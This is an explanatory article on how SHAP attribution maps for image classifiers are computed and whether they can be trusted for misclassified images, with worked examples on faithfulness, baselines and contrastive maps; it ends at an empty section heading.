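# Can SHAP explanations of a misclassified image be trusted when the model is weak on that kind of image?

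## How SHAP explains an image classification

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing the model's output among the parts of the input. For an image classifier, the parts are pixels or patches, and the result is usually a SHAP map, which colours each part of the image by its share of the output, red if it raised the score of a class and blue if it lowered it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. A software library of the same name is still in active development, with version 0.52.0 dated 28 May 2026 (SHAP, *Release notes*, 2026).

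A user may compute a SHAP map to find out why a classifier mislabeled an image of a type it handles badly, such as a sketch or a chest X-ray. If the map shows only a scatter of red and blue specks, the user cannot tell by looking whether it misdescribes what the classifier computes or correctly describes a classifier that has learned no clear pattern for such images.

*Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* describes an example from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, in which a network with 87% accuracy labelled a 0 as a 5. The probability of 5 was barely 1% higher than that of 0, and the two probabilities totalled 54%. The SHAP map for 0 marked the empty middle of the digit, much as a person might. The map for 5 was the hardest to explain, because a few red pixels seemed to have been enough for the network to choose that label.

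### Scores, probabilities and wrong labels

An image classifier computes a score for each class it can assign. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. The image is misclassified if that class is not the true one. The classifier performs the same computation whether the label is correct or incorrect, so no step in it detects the error.

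SHAP explains one of these numbers at a time, so a digit classifier has ten SHAP maps for every image, one per class, and the user has to choose which class to explain. The number may be a probability or a raw score. The current SHAP documentation describes an option to convert probabilities to log-odds, a scale on which separate effects add up more naturally.

### The Shapley value

SHAP is based on a rule from game theory, proposed by Lloyd Shapley in 1953, for dividing a group's winnings among its members when some contributed more than others. SHAP treats the parts of the image as the members and the model's output as the winnings.

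Let $F$ be the set of all parts, and let $v(S)$ be the output for the target class when only the parts in $S$ are visible. The SHAP value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is how much the output changes from revealing part $i$ after the parts in $S$. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The SHAP value is thus the average change from revealing part $i$, taken over every order in which the parts of the image could be revealed.

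Take an image with two patches, A and B. The classifier's output for the target class is 0.10 with neither patch visible, 0.50 with A alone, 0.20 with B alone and 0.70 with both. There are two orders:

| Order | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40 | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 |
| B, then A | 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The patches raise the output by 0.40 and 0.10 on their own, and by 0.60 together. The 0.10 beyond their sum is an interaction, an effect that neither patch has alone. The Shapley formula gives half of it to each patch. *InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) writes the general formula this way, with each interaction, whatever its size, divided equally among the parts involved. The finished map shows 0.45 and 0.15 but does not show the interaction.

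### The sum rule

The two SHAP values add up to 0.60, which is the output for the full image minus the output with nothing visible (0.70 − 0.10). This is true in general:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = v(F) - v(\varnothing)$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy and define two others, missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a part already absent from the input gets a value of zero. Consistency means that if a part contributes at least as much in one model as in another, whatever other parts are visible, its value must be at least as large in that model too. Lundberg and Lee proved that among methods that describe a prediction as a sum with one number per part, only the Shapley formula has all three properties.

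That last condition matters because the theorem identifies the right sum only after we have chosen to describe the prediction as a sum. It doesn't show whether a sum describes a given network well. The sum rule is also a weak check by itself. In the two-patch example, values of 0.30 and 0.30 would also add up to 0.60, but they would be wrong. The rule holds whether or not the label is correct.

### Signs and colours

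A positive SHAP value means that the part raised the output for the target class on average. The usual plot shows positive values in red and negative values in blue. SHAP's *Explain ResNet50 ImageNet classification using Partition explainer* uses ResNet50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For a bird that the network labels an American egret, the map has red over the neck, and the notebook attributes the choice of egret over crane, heron or flamingo to a bump there.

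SHAP maps can also colour blank parts of an image. In the MNIST maps that *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* reproduces, the blank centre of a 0 counts in favour of a 0, and the gap at the top of a 4 counts in favour of a 4 because a stroke there would make it a 9. The article also warns about differences in scale. The range of SHAP values differed by a factor of about ten between two maps of the digit 2, so a strong red stood for very different amounts in each.

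A pale patch can still have strong effects on the model's output, because a SHAP value is an average in which large changes in opposite directions can cancel. Lundberg and Lee's user study used a made-up sickness score that is 5 if a patient has fever or cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both symptoms, the first one added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3, so each symptom gets an average of 1 as its SHAP value. An image patch could be faint red for the same reason.

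### Baselines and masking

The formula requires the classifier's output for images with parts missing, but an ordinary classifier accepts only complete images. Masking therefore replaces the missing parts with substitute content. The baseline is the image or set of images that represents "no information".

Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output over all images that match the given image on the visible parts. For photographs, this would require a good model of what could plausibly lie behind every masked patch, so they propose two shortcuts. One fills the missing parts with content from other images, regardless of whether it suits the rest of the picture. The other fills them from a single average image, which gives the same answer only if the model is linear. Enouen and Liu distinguish conditional Shapley values, which follow the original definition, from marginal ones,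 which use filler from other images, and baseline ones, which use one fixed filler. In practice, all three are called SHAP values.

The image masker in the current SHAP library can fill hidden regions with a fixed value, a blur, or either of two inpainting algorithms, which paint over a gap from its surroundings. This choice determines the base values, which are the model's outputs when the whole photograph is masked and the starting point from which SHAP values are measured. The base values often favour some classes over others. In the SHAP notebook with the egret, they are below 0.001 for most of the 1,000 classes but about 0.20 for one. If the network gave that class a probability of 0.20 for a photograph, the SHAP values for the class would add up to zero. Masked images can also make a classifier behave oddly, which is one reason SHAP may fit a model poorly.

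### Why nobody computes the exact values

Two patches, A and B, require four classifier outputs: with neither patch, with A alone, with B alone, and with both. Each additional patch doubles the number. Sixteen patches require 65,536 runs of the classifier, which is feasible. An MNIST digit has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so treating each pixel separately would require $2^{784}$ runs, or about $10^{236}$. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) note in *ShapBPT* that the exact calculation is at least #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

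Every pixel-level SHAP map of a real photograph is an approximation. Four versions of SHAP are commonly used for images. KernelSHAP and Partition SHAP run the classifier on masked copies of the image and don't require access to the classifier's internals. DeepSHAP and expected gradients use the network's internal calculations.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP turns the problem into a regression, in four steps:

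1. Divide the image into $M$ parts. For photographs these are normally superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, since single pixels are too many.
2. Draw a large number of masks, each a list of which parts are visible.
3. For each mask, fill the other parts from the baseline, run the classifier on the result, and record the output for the target class.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded output from the list of visible parts. The coefficients are the SHAP values.

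The fit does not treat all masked copies alike. A copy with $s$ visible parts has the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With ten parts, a copy that shows only one has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that shows five has a weight of about 0.0014. Copies that show almost none or almost all of the parts get the most weight because they come closest to isolating the effect of one part. The fully masked and fully visible copies have infinite weight, so the fit must satisfy the sum rule.

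In the two-patch example, A alone adds 0.40 and B alone adds 0.10, but the regression's coefficients have to add up to 0.60. The closest fit raises each by the same amount, to 0.45 and 0.15, which are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression gives the Shapley values for any number of parts if it includes every mask. LIME, an earlier method that also fits a linear model to masked copies, uses weights chosen by rule of thumb and generally gives different numbers.

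For images, the regression never includes every mask. The current SHAP documentation gives a default of $2M + 2{,}048$ runs, or 3,616 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 runs for their MNIST digits. Since version 0.47.0, released in March 2025, the software also keeps only the ten strongest features by default. A KernelSHAP map with ten coloured patches on a blank background may therefore look neat because of that setting rather than the classifier.

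### Partition SHAP

When a user supplies an image masker, the SHAP library runs Partition SHAP by default. It cuts the image in half along the longer side, then keeps halving the resulting regions until it reaches single pixels or its limit on model runs.

The first cut works like the two-patch example: half A gets the average of what it adds with B masked and what it adds with B visible. If A then splits into A1 and A2, A1 gets the average of what it adds in four settings, which are with everything else masked, with A2 visible, with B visible, and with both visible. An ordinary Shapley calculation would also include settings where only part of B is visible. Keeping B either fully visible or fully masked reduces the computation.

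The game-theory name for the resulting numbers is Owen values. Rashid and colleagues write the rule as a recursion. Let $Q$ be the parts already visible and $T$ the region that contains pixel $i$. If $T$ splits into $T_1$, with the pixel in it, and $T_2$, then

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2,\,T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1)$$

If $T$ does not split any further, every pixel in it gets an equal share of what the region adds:

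$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \frac{v(Q \cup T) - v(Q)}{|T|}$$

This equal division is the reason why Partition SHAP maps consist of flat rectangles.

The computation needed for a complete hierarchy with $d$ levels of cuts grows as $4^d$. This is the square of the number of final regions, $2^d$, which agrees with the quadratic running time in the SHAP documentation. Quadratic time is far better than exponential but still too slow for all the pixels of a photograph. The software therefore works within a limited number of model runs and at each step splits the region with the largest total value. The SHAP notebook recommends 300 to 500 runs and uses 5,000 for a finer map.

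Owen values equal Shapley values when the model is linear but can differ when it is not. One advantage of Owen values is that if the hierarchy keeps strongly dependent pixels together, the group's credit does not depend on how the model responds when only part of the group is masked. Rectangles may not keep such pixels together, since a cut at the midline may run through the bird rather than between the bird and the sky. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) argues that both axis-aligned grids and a common segmentation method violate consistency properties that a hierarchy should have. Rashid and colleagues build their hierarchy from the bottom up, first merging neighbouring pixels of similar colour. In their experiments, this located objects with fewer model runs than the rectangles needed. The classifier is the same in both cases, so some of what a Partition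 SHAP map shows comes from how the image is divided.

### DeepSHAP

DeepSHAP replaces the many masked copies with a calculation inside the network. It extends DeepLIFT, a method that explains why the network's output for an image differs from its output for a reference image.

The software first runs both images through the network and records the activation of every unit. It then works backwards from the output for the target class. At each small component, such as a pooling unit, it divides the change in that component's output among the component's inputs. Shapley values are easy to compute at this scale. Dividing an input's share by the change in the input itself gives a multiplier, the effect per unit of change:

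$$m_i = \frac{\phi_i}{x_i - E[x_i]}$$

The software combines multipliers across layers much as the chain rule combines derivatives, multiplying them along each path through the network and adding up the paths. It then multiplies each pixel's multiplier by the difference between the pixel's value and its value in the reference image. It repeats this with each of a set of background images as the reference and averages the results.

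The method needs a background set and a TensorFlow or PyTorch network built from layers for which the library has a rule. The SHAP documentation describes 100 background images as good and 1,000 as very good, and SHAP's *Front Page DeepExplainer MNIST Example* draws 100 at random from the training set. The division can be exact within one simple component, but the overall result is approximate because the method joins the components as if the network were linear between them. *DeepLiftShap*, from the explanation library Captum, states the assumptions as independent features and a linear explanation model. By default, the SHAP library checks that the values obey the sum rule. A failed check clearly indicates a problem, but a map can pass even if it spreads the total over the wrong pixels.

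DeepSHAP produced the maps of the misread 0. *Exploring SHAP explanations for image classification* acknowledges that the background set was small and was balanced across the digits only by a simple manual check. The article leaves open whether a larger, more balanced set would have changed the maps much.

### Expected gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes as each pixel changes slightly. Taken at the image itself it can miss a great deal, because a network that is already certain of a label may hardly react to small changes. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, therefore adds up the gradients along a straight path from a reference image to the actual one. Expected gradients does the same with many reference images. innsight's *Expected Gradients*, the manual page of an R package, gives the formula:

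$$\phi = E_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x - x') \times \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x}\right]$$

The software randomly picks a background image $x'$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. It blends the background image with the image being explained, in the proportion set by $\alpha$, and computes the gradient of the target output at the blended image. It multiplies the gradient at each pixel by the difference between the image being explained and the background image at that pixel, then averages the results over many draws (200 by default in the SHAP library). Captum's *GradientShap* also adds random noise to the input.

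The classifier must be differentiable, as neural networks generally are, and the user needs access to its gradients. The values approximate a relative of the Shapley value for games with infinitely many players, in which parts fade in gradually instead of switching on one by one. They satisfy the sum rule only in the limit of many draws, so a map from 200 draws has some random error in both its total and its details. SHAP's *Explain an Intermediate Layer of VGG16 on ImageNet* applies the method to the seventh layer of a photograph classifier rather than to the pixels, because explaining a prediction in terms of the original image is harder. The resulting map is coarser, and its values belong to the features the network has computed by that layer.

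## What it means to trust an explanation of a wrong prediction

Trusting a SHAP map of a misclassified image may mean any of four things. The map is faithful if it correctly shows what the classifier's output depends on. It is plausible if it highlights what a person would expect to matter. It is useful if it helps someone notice the error or find its cause. It is true to the world if the parts it highlights distinguish the classes, whether or not the classifier uses them.

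Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers confuse faithfulness with plausibility, and gave Lundberg and Lee's original SHAP paper as an example. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, because a judge or other user would believe it and act on it.

### Each standard without the others

If the few red pixels in the map of the misread 0 pushed the network towards 5, the map for 5 would be faithful. But nobody would recognize those pixels as the mark of a 5, they don't separate fives from zeros in general, and knowing about them would give a developer little idea what to fix.

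A map can also look plausible without showing anything about how the model made its prediction. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) compares several attribution methods with an edge detector, a program that outlines the objects in a picture without using any classifier. The outlines looked strikingly like some of the methods' maps and often coincided with what seemed relevant to the class. But the edge detector draws the same outline of a bird whichever network labelled it, so the outline can't help find a fault in a particular network. It also marks the features egrets share with herons as strongly as the features that distinguish them.

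Jacovi and Goldberg invented a text example of an explanation that is useful and nothing more, and it carries over easily to images. In the image version, software would colour random patches of the object when the label is right and random patches of the background when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust labels with coloured backgrounds, and would catch more errors. But the patches on a misclassified image would look irrelevant, and would have no connection with what the classifier computed or with the real differences between the classes.

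The remaining case is a map that is true to the world but not to the network. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network that inferred people's sex from photographs of the retina with 86.5% accuracy, although clinicians know of no distinct differences between male and female retinas. Suppose the difference lies in a pattern of blood vessels that a second network never learned. A map that credited the vessels for the second network's output would correctly show where the sexes differ, but not what the network used. It would look odd to an eye doctor, and anyone using it to find the network's fault would look in the wrong place.

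Some versions of SHAP can give credit to an input the model didn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. Marginal Shapley values gave body mass index no credit, but conditional ones gave it some because it correlates with measurements the model did use.

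Experiments also show that an explanation can improve by one standard without improving by another. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted pictures of clothing onto photographic backgrounds and added a false clue to the class, such as a coloured square in the corner. They tried several ways of training networks to rely on the clothing, then used six attribution methods, including SHAP, to map which parts of each image mattered to the prediction. Training that acted directly on the maps moved up to 14 percentage points more of their importance onto the clothing, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the clue no longer matched the class. Training on images with the background removed raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps' plausibility less. In one setting with misleading backgrounds, this training made the network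 more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but the faithfulness scores of all six methods fell.

Evidence on whether explanations help people is mixed. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (Shen and Huang, 2020), 150 online workers were shown misclassified images with their correct labels and guessed which wrong label the classifier had chosen. Workers who also saw visual explanations guessed less accurately, by roughly 10%. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites an experiment in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions with explanation maps than with the black box alone, partly because they more often overruled wrong predictions. Neither result measures faithfulness, and the example of the coloured backgrounds shows that a map can help people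 catch errors without describing the classifier at all.

### The argument from the wrong answer

The case for dismissing the map of a misclassified image usually goes unstated. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The classifier labelled this image wrongly, and it often mislabels images of this type.
2. The map contains no information about the classes except what comes from this classifier.
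3. Whatever comes from an unreliable source is unreliable.
4. Therefore, the map is unreliable.

The first premise is true in this case, and the second is close enough to true. The baseline and the division into patches also affect the map, but neither contains information about what the image really shows. The third premise is the problem because it doesn't specify what the source is unreliable about. A photograph of a stopped clock shows the wrong time but is still an accurate photograph of the clock. In the same way, a SHAP map can accurately describe how the model reached a wrong prediction.

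An explanation of a wrong prediction can still be faithful to the model. A misclassification has causes inside the network, just as a correct classification does. Particular pixel values raised the score of one class above the others, and a map that identifies them is faithful even if the label is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we should be able to interpret wrong predictions just as we do right ones. They advise against judging faithfulness by correct answers that people supply, since this rewards maps for matching what the model should have done. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that an explanation can be poor because the model performs poorly, yet still be highly faithful to the model.

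*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) gives an example of an explanation in words rather than colours. Its method tests candidate phrases and keeps those that most raise the predicted class's score when their meaning is added to the network's internal features. For a jay that a network had labelled a little blue heron, the method returned "wetland habitat". Most of the training photographs of little blue herons show wetlands, so the phrase points to a likely cause of the error. Two earlier methods returned "bird in motion" and "foraging behavior", which could describe almost any bird.

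Yamauchi and colleagues also scored the explanations of 100 misclassified images for each of five networks. On every network, the average influence of the chosen phrases was at least as high as in their general sample of 1,000 images. For ResNet-18, it was 0.190, compared with 0.132 in the general sample. The software selects phrases by their influence, which partly explains the high scores, but influential phrases were no harder to find when the image was misclassified.

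It is easy to blame an explanation for its model's mistake. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which analyzes software that detects toxic comments, attributes "serious weaknesses" to SHAP on misclassified comments because it sometimes highlighted a single swear word or political term in a comment that was harmless in context. But if the classifier flagged the comment because of that word, the SHAP values were right and the weakness was in the classifier. Deleting the word and running the classifier again would help show whether the word caused the error.

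The argument holds for conclusions about the world. Here the user wants to learn what distinguishes the classes, and the map's only source of evidence is the classifier. In *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) generated 20 features of pure noise and a target unrelated to any of them, then trained a model on so few examples that it fit chance patterns. SHAP correctly identified the features that the model used. But all of them were irrelevant by a different measure, based on how much each feature helps with new data. It would therefore have been wrong to conclude from the SHAP values that any of these features determined the target.

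A weak model may also miss features that do matter. Scholz and Bürkner (2022), in *Prediction Can Be Safely Used as a Proxy for Explanation*, describe this as the standard reason for caution about explanations from models that predict badly. They fitted 1,728,000 regression models in simulations and found that good predictions are not enough either, unless the model is consistent with the real causes. Dembinsky and colleagues' results with false clues suggest the same for images. As the clue matched the class more closely, the networks did better on test images that shared it and worse on those where it was random. Even two models that make the same predictions can have different maps, as *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out, so neither map alone can establish which features matter in the world.

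All this leaves a conclusion about the world unsupported, but not necessarily false. In the misread 0, the map for the true class marked the empty middle, which does help to distinguish a 0 from an 8, as we know because we can read digits. Nobody has the knowledge to check a map of a retina in the same way. The retinal network's accuracy on photographs from another hospital was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of the retina. Maps of its mistakes on diseased eyes would be poor evidence of how male and female retinas differ.

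### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to post hoc explanations, which are added to a finished model, whether or not the prediction is right. "Explanations must be wrong", she writes, because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. If explanations are right 90% of the time, a user who can't tell which 10% are wrong has no reason to trust any of them. For high-stakes decisions, she recommends models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

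She is right even for an image with only two patches. Adding each patch's SHAP value (0.45 for A, 0.15 for B) to the output of 0.10 for the fully masked image implies an output of 0.55 with only A visible and 0.25 with only B visible. The classifier's actual outputs were 0.50 and 0.20, so the map overestimates both by 0.05, which is half the interaction between the patches.

The reply is that 0.05 is a quantity, and users can decide whether it is small enough for their purpose. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) defines a measure for the gap:

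$$\text{infidelity} = E_I\left[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x-I)]\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a change to the image $x$, such as removing a patch. The map implies that the output will drop by $\phi^\top I$, and the actual drop is $f(x)-f(x-I)$. Infidelity is the average squared difference between these two drops. If we remove A or B with equal probability, the map's infidelity is 0.0025. Values of 0.30 for both A and B also satisfy the sum rule, but their infidelity is 0.025, ten times as large.

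The result depends on which changes we include. When we remove one patch at a time, values of 0.50 and 0.20 have no error, so they score better than the SHAP values. If we also count the removal of both patches, the SHAP values score better, because 0.50 and 0.20 add up to 0.70, but the classifier's output falls by only 0.60. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that such reversals also occur between different measures. It compares infidelity with sufficiency (how well the prediction holds when only the highlighted parts remain) and comprehensiveness (how far the score falls without those parts). Any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that asking for a "faithful" explanation is an incomplete requirement, and that whoever measures faithfulness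 has to justify the choice of comparisons by what the explanation is for.

That weakens the reply to Rudin but does not defeat it. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept that an explanation loses information, and propose judging faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks, kinds of input or even single inputs. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, adds that the natural sciences routinely use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, and do not require strict fidelity to the truth. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that such simplifications are acceptable as long as people stay aware of where they depart from the model. For misclassified images, this means measuring the gap between explanation and model on those images. A small average gap on easy photographs would not make the maps for sketches trustworthy if those were the bad 10%.

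Rudin also objects that a correct map can leave out too much, a problem that measuring the gap doesn't address. In her example, the maps of one photograph for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked essentially the same, both centred on the dog. The sum rule gives SHAP some protection, because the values for two classes must have different totals if revealing the image raises one score more than the other. But a user still can't tell from red over the dog's face what the network does with the face.

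### Four causes of a confusing map

Confusing SHAP maps are fairly common in practice. *Machine-learning-enabled interpretation of tribological deformation patterns in large-scale MD data* (2025) applied Partition SHAP to images from simulations of materials under friction. Many of the maps were intuitive, but in many others the influential regions did not fit the class the network had predicted, and a coherent explanation was often hard to find. Such mismatches can have at least four causes.

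One possible problem is poor fit, where SHAP describes the network badly, for example because the network behaves strangely on masked images. Masking the areas marked reddest on the map should then change the network's score by much less than their SHAP values imply. Poor fit does not depend on the network's accuracy, and could equally spoil the maps of correctly labelled images.

If a SHAP map is hard to read because the model is weak, the map should still match the model's behaviour. A model that had learned this type of image properly would tend to produce a clearer map under the same SHAP settings.

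The image may be ambiguous, or its official label may be wrong. *Unblind Your Apps* (2020) examined 98 cases in which a model's description of a picture button in a mobile app differed from the reference description. In 41 cases the model's description was an acceptable alternative, and in three the reference was wrong. If this is the cause, people who see the image without its label should disagree about it or agree with the classifier, and more accurate classifiers should also be less certain about it. The map for the predicted class may look sensible. The errors would also be tied to particular images, whereas a weak model has trouble across the whole data type.

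The last possibility is that the reader expects the wrong thing. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) notes that image networks use different features from those people use. Yamauchi and colleagues found that "glass aquarium" strongly influenced a prediction of "goldfish". A faithful map with red over the glass would puzzle a reader who was looking for fins. In such a case, the map should pass checks against the network's behaviour, and maps of some correct predictions should be puzzling in similar ways. The map should make sense once the reader learns what the network uses, or that a blank area can count as evidence.

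These causes can occur together. A network trained on photographs may be weak on sketches, and black filler may also add edges to a sketch that the network treats as drawn lines. The same sketch might pass for either a horse or a donkey, and the reader might expect the map to show red on the ears. If masking then shows that the map does not match the network's behavior, the map is a poor fit, but a more faithful map of the same network might be just as hard to read.

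## Explaining the predicted class, the true class and the difference between them

SHAP can produce at least three maps for a misclassified image. The map for the predicted class shows which parts of the image raised or lowered that class's score. The map for the true class shows the same for the correct label's score. The map of the difference between the two scores shows which parts put the wrong class ahead. In the terms of *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (2020), the first two maps address "Why P?", a question about a single class, and the third addresses "Why P, rather than Q?", a question about two competing classes.

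People who ask about an error usually want to know why one class scored higher than another. If a classifier labels a jay as a heron, the bird's beak may raise the scores for "heron" and "jay" by the same large amount. The map for "heron" would then correctly show the beak in red, but the beak would not explain why "heron" scored higher.

### Subtracting one map from the other

Let $v_w(S)$ and $v_t(S)$ be the scores of the wrong class and the true class when only the parts in $S$ are visible, and let $d(S) = v_w(S) - v_t(S)$ be the lead of the wrong class. Revealing part $i$ changes the lead by

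$$d(S \cup \{i\}) - d(S) = \bigl[v_w(S \cup \{i\}) - v_w(S)\bigr] - \bigl[v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)\bigr]$$

A SHAP value is a weighted average of such changes, and the weights are the same for every class. Averaging both sides therefore gives

$$\phi_i^{\,w-t} = \phi_i^{\,w} - \phi_i^{\,t}$$

Subtracting the true class's SHAP map from the predicted class's map gives the SHAP map for the difference between the two class scores, provided that both maps use the same image parts, the same baseline and the same kind of score.

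Suppose an image has two patches with these SHAP values:

| | Patch one | Patch two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| True class | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Patch one raises both scores equally, so the wrong class's whole lead comes from patch two. Someone who compared the two maps by eye would probably blame patch one for the error, because it has the highest value in each map. If the patches do not interact and both scores are zero when everything is masked, masking patch one leaves the wrong class ahead, 0.20 to 0.05, so the label stays wrong, and masking patch two leaves the classes tied at 0.30.

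By the sum rule, the wrong class's lead on the full image equals its lead on the fully masked image (the difference between the two base values) plus the total of the difference map. Suppose the wrong class starts 0.20 ahead on the masked image, and each of the two patches has a value of −0.05 in the difference map. The wrong class still wins by 0.10, although both patches favour the true class. The difference map would be entirely blue, so a user who ignored the base values would find no cause for the error in it.

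Subtraction also discards information. A patch with a difference of 0.15 could add 0.20 to the wrong class and 0.05 to the true class, add 0.15 to the wrong class and not affect the true class, or add 0.10 to the wrong class and take 0.05 from the true class. The difference map is therefore most useful alongside the two maps it comes from. In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) draw similar distinctions between shared, one-sided and directly contrastive effects, but for visual concepts that software extracts from a network, such as a texture or an object part. They divide the lead of one class over another among these concepts. On pairs of ImageNet classes, they found behaviour specific to the pair that the usual single-class importance scores did not capture.

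Errors in approximate SHAP values can matter more after subtraction. An error of 0.05 in a map is small compared with a value of 0.30, but it is a third of the 0.15 that explains the mistake in the example. If the software draws new random masks for each class, the difference map contains the random errors of both maps. Using the same masks for both classes cancels the errors the maps share. Partition SHAP may split different regions in separate runs, and KernelSHAP's default limit of ten features may keep different patches for the two classes. Having the software explain the score difference directly is simpler than subtracting maps. Subtracting by eye is the least reliable method, since each plot may have its own colour scale.

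### Raw scores and probabilities

The same image can have quite different maps depending on whether SHAP explains a class's raw score or its probability after softmax. If the table's values for the two patches are raw scores and the network has only these two classes, each class has a probability of 0.50 when everything is masked. Revealing patch one raises both scores by 0.30, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. Revealing patch two raises the probability of the wrong class to 0.537, whether or not patch one is visible. The SHAP values for that probability are therefore 0 for patch one and 0.037 for patch two. The raw-score map is reddest on patch one and the probability map leaves it blank, although each map is faithful to the output it explains.

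In a two-class network the probability map for the true class is the exact mirror image of the map for the wrong class, because the two probabilities add up to 1. With more classes, a probability map compares the target class with all its rivals at once. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves this for Grad-CAM, an attribution method that builds a coarse map from a network's late internal features and the gradient of the class score:

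$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k \left(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\right)$$

Here $E_c^{\text{pre}}$ is the Grad-CAM map for the raw score of class $c$, $E_c^{\text{post}}$ is the map for its probability, and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The probability map is a sum of difference maps, each weighted by the probability of the rival class. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) also concludes that explaining the softmax output gives a weighted contrast between classes, while explaining the raw score does not.

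A map for one class's probability mixes that class's contrasts with all the other classes. In the misread 0, the network gave 5 and 0 probabilities of about 0.27 each and spread the rest over the other eight digits. In a Grad-CAM map for the probability of 5, the contrast with 0 would therefore have only about 37% of the weight, and the contrasts with the other eight digits would have the rest. SHAP has no equally simple formula, because the probabilities change as it masks more of the image, but its probability maps mix the contrasts in a similar way.

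The choice between raw scores and probabilities matters most when explaining the true class of a misclassified image, because another class scored higher. *Score-CAM* (2019), which introduces a method similar to Grad-CAM that doesn't use gradients, shows a photograph of a dog and a cat that a network labelled as a dog. The map for "cat" covered both animals when the method used raw scores, but only the cat when it used probabilities, even though "cat" was less probable than "dog". A raw-score map for the true class of a misclassified image may likewise highlight parts that raise the wrong class's score even more.

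Another weakness of raw scores is that their maps can change when the predictions do not. Adding the same amount to every class score leaves the probabilities, and therefore the label, unchanged. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) altered a network in this way, using an amount that depended on one corner of its last pooling layer. This strongly distorted the Grad-CAM maps of the raw scores but did not change the maps of the probabilities. In the two-patch example, adding 1.00 to both scores whenever patch one is visible would change the maps to (1.30, 0.20) and (1.30, 0.05) without changing how the network classifies any image.

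The difference map is immune to this change, since the added amount cancels and the values remain (0, 0.15). It can also be read in terms of probabilities, because softmax implies

$$z_w - z_t = \log\frac{p_w}{p_t}$$

where $z_w$ and $z_t$ are the raw scores of the wrong class and the true class. The map of the raw-score difference is therefore also the map of how many times more probable the wrong class is than the true one, on a logarithmic scale. The log-odds option in the SHAP library measures something else, since it compares each class with all the others combined. Subtracting two log-odds maps generally gives a different result.

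For explaining a single class, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally recommends probabilities over pre-softmax scores. It makes an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can almost vanish when the network is nearly certain, and suggests the logarithm of the probability as a third option. Vanishing gradients are less of a problem for integrated gradients and don't affect KernelSHAP or Partition SHAP.

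### Where the maps of errors point

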